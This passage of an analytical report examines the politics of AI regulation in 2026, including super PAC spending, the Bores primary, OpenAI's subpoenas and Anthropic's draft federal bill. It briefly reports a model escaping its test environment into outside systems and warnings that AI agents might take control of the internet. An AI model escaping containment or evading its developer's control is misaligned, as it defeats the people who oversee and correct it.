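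These ties are a poor guide to a group's positions. MIRI has received money from two of Anthropic's early investors, directly or through a foundation, yet it wants an international agreement that would end Anthropic's main business.

### Two theories about companies and rules

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, tried to explain why companies sometimes support costly rules on their own industry. The title refers to laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed their legal competitors for a day. Regulators were also content with the laws because they were easy to administer.

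Yandle argued that companies want regulators to protect them from competition, technological change and losses, and that they succeed most often when a real public concern gives the rule a respectable purpose. Such rules are hard to repeal because the companies and the campaigners both defend them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude".

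In the AI version of the theory, the campaigners are the Baptists and some of the large developers are the bootleggers. The theory predicts that those developers will support rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves, and that the campaigners will welcome the help. A compute threshold is at least simple, and Yandle thought regulators like simple rules.

Regulatory capture is a broader idea. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), following the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, defines it as the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any form. The paper argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know they lack expertise seek it from companies with a stake in the answer. Capture theory predicts rules that suit the companies they cover, with mild duties, standards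 that developers write for themselves, and a weak regulator.

Researchers have begun to apply the idea of regulatory capture to AI policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2024 interview study on capture, by Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, and a 2025 paper by Yew and Judge on the use of "AI safety" arguments against regulatory oversight.

The bootlegger and regulatory capture theories differ most over strict rules. A bootlegger may want a strict rule if someone else bears the cost, while a company that has captured its regulator would prefer a mild one. Neither theory requires the company to be dishonest. Anthropic's leaders could sincerely fear a catastrophe and also profit from a law meant to prevent it, so the useful evidence is what the company asks for, who would pay for it, and whether campaigners agree to it.

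Ball doubts that AI companies are the only candidates for either role. Technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep competitors out. A central AI regulator would also attract lawyers, teachers, health companies and other groups whose incomes AI threatens.

### Anthropic's $40 million and the rival network

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

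Leading the Future, a network that wants one light national framework in place of state AI laws, started in August 2025. By June 2026 it had received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, and $100 million connected with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a large stake in OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global policy helped conceive the network, though OpenAI says it is independent of the network. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state contests through its own committees.

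Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used successfully in 2024. Its advertisements are about the economy or immigration and often don't mention AI (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026).

Public First is the network on the other side. Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, founded it in late 2025, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025). Carson is also ARI's president. The network consists of three super PACs and a non-profit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. The non-profit had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

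Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and the same again in July. In July Anthropic (2026) stated that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate. Most observers had assumed that the first gift would pay for election advertisements, until an Anthropic spokesperson said otherwise in Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Anthropic had provided about a quarter of the group's funding by the end of June. Scripps News (2026) reported that the company's share was half, but it compared both gifts with an $80 million total announced before the second one.

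The restriction is weaker than it looks, because a non-profit that receives $20 million for public education can spend less of its other income on education and pass more of it to super PACs. An early count in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action had passed on at least $5.5 million from donors it would not identify. The article calls this ironic for a group whose first policy priority is transparency. Leading the Future names all the donors to its main super PAC, though it also funds a non-profit that doesn't name its donors.

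People at Anthropic also gave money directly to the super PACs, without the company's restriction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). Several employees together gave $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. The company also has a separate, employee-funded committee, AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates of both parties. Federal law limits each employee's contribution to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

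### The Bores primary

The two networks opposed each other in New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran in the June primary on a platform that included mandatory safety testing and a possible kill switch. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Its advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at the software company Palantir, although a Palantir co-founder is one of the network's donors.

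Super PACs that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting Bores. More than $13 million came from Public First's Democratic committee, $3.3 million from a group funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from a group backed by AI workers and people in the safety movement. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about four percentage points, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

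Outside money on the two sides was almost equal. Lasher's winning side had the $8 million plus at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, New York's former mayor, against $19 million on the other. Governor Kathy Hochul and the district's retiring representative also endorsed Lasher, and he was the favourite throughout.

Bores's chances may even have improved after Leading the Future attacked him. On the prediction market Kalshi, they rose from 10% when the network entered the race to 31% on the day before the vote. The attacks brought him national publicity and many donations. But the safety groups also ran advertisements in those months, so the rise can't be attributed to either side's spending alone.

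Leading the Future was also trying to frighten other politicians. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, partly as a warning to others. If the same tactic worked here, it deterred legislators from introducing some bills, and nobody can count those. Lasher, at least, promised in his victory speech to take no cues from either AI company.

### What the November results can show

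Both networks claimed success after the election on 3 November. The sums and results below come mostly from NDTV Profit, which carried a Bloomberg report:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants** | Stricter oversight of AI | A light national framework in place of state laws |
| **Spent on the midterms** | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| **Spent on the Bores primary** | $13 million to $15 million for him | More than $8 million against him |
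| **Candidates elected to Congress** | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time |

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time, compared with 59% for the other network's, but many of them were running in safe seats. If a group gives money to 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning, about 38 of them will win even if the money has no effect. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept in which only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then mostly stopped.

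Public First's wins are also hard to interpret, because Democrats gained seats across the country, including in places where they rarely win, and many candidates campaigned against technology companies without its help. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Sherrod Brown, Fairshake's target two years earlier, returned to the Senate by appealing to voters' unease about data centres.

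A winning candidate may also ignore the donor's wishes. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the House candidates who benefited most from its spending, calls for federal guardrails.

A change in how legislators vote or what they propose would be better evidence of influence, but the new Congress has not yet met. Leading the Future has the easier task there because it only needs to prevent a law. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

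Some of the industry's donors have become more cautious. Brockman cancelled a second planned gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested over the Bores race. Another large donor, the investor Ron Conway, said he would not give again, and Meta took back $25 million of its $65 million. Conway and Meta made their decisions in the autumn, when polls pointed to a Democratic victory, so they may have been protecting their access to the next Congress rather than changing their minds.

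### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI was converting into a for-profit company and fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who accused it of abandoning its original mission. As part of that case it subpoenaed non-profits that had criticised the conversion. NBC News counted at least seven by October.

Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, the watchdog that later complained about GPT-5.3-Codex. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* reports Johnston's account that an OpenAI representative came to his home and demanded every text message and document about the company's restructuring, and details of conversations with former employees, congressional offices and potential investors. Johnston said that insurers later refused to cover the Midas Project because of the publicity, and suggested that this could silence an organisation as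 effectively as intimidation.

OpenAI suspected that Musk was paying its critics. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the Midas Project had appeared "suddenly" around the time Musk sued, and that this raised questions about its funding. Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old, had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and had criticised Musk's AI company, xAI, even more harshly than OpenAI.

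OpenAI subpoenaed Encode too. It had a better reason to ask about Encode's links with Musk, because Encode had filed a legal brief supporting his attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring. But Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said OpenAI also asked for Encode's communications about SB 53, a bill then before California's legislature.

Companies often demand evidence from outsiders in large lawsuits, and OpenAI could fairly ask whether a rival was funding its critics. But that doesn't explain why it needed to know what a small non-profit had told congressional offices. Whatever OpenAI intended, answering such a demand costs a group with a few employees much more than sending it costs OpenAI.

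The episode is evidence against a comfortable alliance between companies and campaigners. It is weaker evidence about compute thresholds, because the main dispute was over who would control OpenAI and profit from it.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's proposals for federal law are a more direct test, because they show what a company that supports regulation would write for itself. Anthropic (2026) published the first version in June, as the Advanced AI Framework. It would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

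- it develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

This trigger is broader than the states' because its compute threshold is a tenth of theirs and its spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no products. It would still miss a model like DeepSeek-V3. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may need less compute in future and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities.

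Covered developers would test for the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months, which would also cover models they use only internally if those are substantially riskier. An independent evaluator would publish a review of each report. The government could fine a developer in proportion to its worldwide revenue.

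The framework also says that governments need a way to block dangerous models, and offers several designs. In the one it describes most fully, an agency could stop further releases if a developer skipped its reports, used an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little access. It could also do so if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. One optional safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk, so a lenient evaluator could leave the government without grounds to act.

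Anthropic wrote that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, it wrote, preemption should cover only functions that Congress "has expressly chosen to occupy", such as catastrophic-risk testing.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sets nearly the same condition. It uses the same phrase about what Congress has chosen to occupy and much the same examples, so either one document drew on the other or both drew on a common source. Since ARI's president co-founded the network that Anthropic funds, this overlap is the clearest sign of how closely the two sides work together. It doesn't show that ARI took the position for money. The condition protects state laws, which ARI was already defending, and ARI also insists that the government keep the final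 authority over any private evaluators.

### The draft bill of autumn 2026

On 16 October, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft as a legal version of the June framework, but gives size conditions only for the framework. The draft would require safety testing, public reports, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result.

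Anthropic's draft bill would give the US government a narrow power to block AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could use it only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

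Campaigners who rarely agree on what they want united against a leaked Anthropic draft of an AI regulation bill. Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes the newsletter thezvi, collected their responses in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Calvin wrote that the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does, because it would stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model and make it extremely hard for a federal court to do so. To get a model blocked, the agency would have to show in detail that no alternative would work, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same complaint about courts. Bores argued that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's own framework and in places weaker than state law, so by the company's June standard it should not override any state law.

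Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered. He thought its rules on auditors' access to information were better than the FRONTIER Act's. But the bill gave officials almost no power to write detailed rules, and it didn't require evaluators to hold a government licence. Without licences, he expected evaluators to compete for customers by being cheap and undemanding. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests this concern is justified.

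Bullock also saw a legitimate reason to keep the emergency power weak, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a stronger power. Anthropic had some reason to fear this after the government's unexplained order in June. The order also gave the company a commercial reason to want the government to have to go through a judge.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the critics within days, and thezvi reproduced much of what he wrote. He said that a few congressional offices had asked to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. On the main objections he answered:

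- **Preemption.** It should be narrow, but some members of Congress won't pass a bill without it. Anthropic would revise the wording to match its framework better and leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and in requiring developers to be able to shut models down.
- **Blocking.** Courts should apply a meaningful standard, though not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. Export controls and other national security powers would remain.
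- **The harm threshold.** The figures came from California law, and it was probably time to reconsider them.
- **The summer's incidents.** The draft would let a court stop a company's internal use of a model, and would require a report when a model escapes its test environment and gets into outside systems.

The last of these improves on SB 53 because it would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. The promise to revise the preemption clause is a partial concession to Bores's point. Mowshowitz was not persuaded. He thought the government must be able to stop a model first and argue about it in court afterwards, since some mistakes with frontier AI would be impossible to undo.

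The draft fits capture theory better than Yandle's theory. Its most valuable terms for Anthropic are relief from state rules and protection from officials, and Anthropic's competitors would also get both. OpenAI's federal proposal has a similar emphasis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal specifies preemption of state law far more fully than how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who should assess it.

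Mother Jones (2026) reports that Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. By December, however, the main bill in Congress had moved away from the favourable terms the company sought, towards leaving stricter state laws in force.

### Employees and the pace of development

Employees of AI companies don't always want what their employers want. In July 2026 employees published a letter on pacing AI development, and companies endorsed it. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, warning that a group of AI agents might take control of "the entire internet" within six to twelve months.

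On Yandle's theory, the leading companies could be supporting limits to protect themselves. If every company must slow down, the ones in front are less likely to be overtaken, much as manufacturers gain when they agree to limit output. But a company that feared the technology would also ask for limits on everyone, because stopping alone would give a competitor the lead. Seeing whether the companies accept a limit that someone else can enforce against them would help distinguish the two explanations.

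By December, the companies had not backed controls on the pace of AI development in legislation, and until they do, endorsing the idea requires little of them. Anthropic's draft bill contained nothing on pace. Cimino said that some of the ideas were too new to turn into legal language, and that the company would study how the government could adjust the speed of the whole industry.

Employees have had more effect on election money. Brockman's withdrawn $25 million exceeded everything the safety super PACs spent on Bores, and the withdrawal followed pressure from inside OpenAI. Workers at AI companies also gave more than $450,000 directly to Bores's campaign. Companies compete hard for a few thousand specialists, so they have reason to listen when these employees object. Campaigners who treat each company as a single opponent may overlook some of their most useful supporters among its staff.

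### Do the radical groups help the moderate ones?

A group that demands a halt might make an audit requirement seem moderate by comparison, or it might make everyone who worries about AI look extreme. Social scientists call either result a radical flank effect. No study seems to have measured it for AI, so the closest evidence comes from other movements.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found in online experiments about animal rights and climate change, published in 2022, that people supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical one. The effect came from radical tactics, such as damaging property, not from radical demands. A British survey before and after Just Stop Oil's motorway protests in 2022 likewise found that people who had become more aware of the protesters identified more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group.

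Neither result applies easily to AI campaigns. MIRI and ControlAI make radical demands but use conventional methods, such as publishing research papers and meeting legislators. Judging by the experiments, their demands alone would do little to help Encode. The studies also measured public sympathy, but whether an AI bill becomes law often depends on a governor or a few committee members.

The politics of 2026 offer only hints about whether pressure from campaigners helps or does harm. Mowshowitz says that a power to stop a company's internal use of a model would once have been unthinkable in a bill, but it now appears in a frontier developer's draft. He credits the Hugging Face breach, which is a much simpler explanation than pressure from PauseAI. There is also little sign that the campaigners did harm. Legislators introduced the FRONTIER Act and a ban on superintelligence within a few months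 of each other, and supporters of the Act did not have to defend the ban.

### Do safety rules entrench the largest companies?

Critics have long argued that Anthropic wants regulation to hold back competitors, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). They also say that Amodei warns of dangers while building increasingly capable models. Anthropic and Amodei say their concern is sincere.

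The charge has a sound economic basis. Much of the cost of complying with a safety law is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, testers and auditors however much it sells. Fixed costs give large companies an advantage, so venture capital firms that invest in start-ups have good reason to fear such costs.

The usual answer to the charge that thresholds keep out challengers is that they burden only the large companies. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* noted that the bill was aimed at companies with highly capable models and meant to spare smaller providers. A law that adds costs for the leaders and none for most of their challengers is unlikely to keep challengers out. Meta also set aside $65 million in election money for a campaign against state AI laws, which it probably would not have done if safety rules protected the largest companies.

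This answer works well for companies far below the threshold but less well for those just above it. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. The smaller company is also the most likely new competitor at the frontier. Still, $5 million is trivial compared with the cost of training a leading model, so today's disclosure laws probably don't keep anyone out. A licence that took a year to obtain could keep competitors out. A ban on training above a certain amount of compute would leave existing leaders with models that nobody else could lawfully match, unless the ban covered those models too.

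Other items on Anthropic's list would do more to hold back rivals than any compute threshold. When it announced its second gift to Public First Action, the company also called for tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against unauthorised distillation of its models. Both would mainly hurt Chinese developers and companies that offer similar capabilities more cheaply. Anthropic presents these measures as a way to keep democracies ahead. MIRI, which would close Anthropic's laboratories, also wants strict control of chips and asks for some of the same rules, but its aim is to let governments stop the race altogether.
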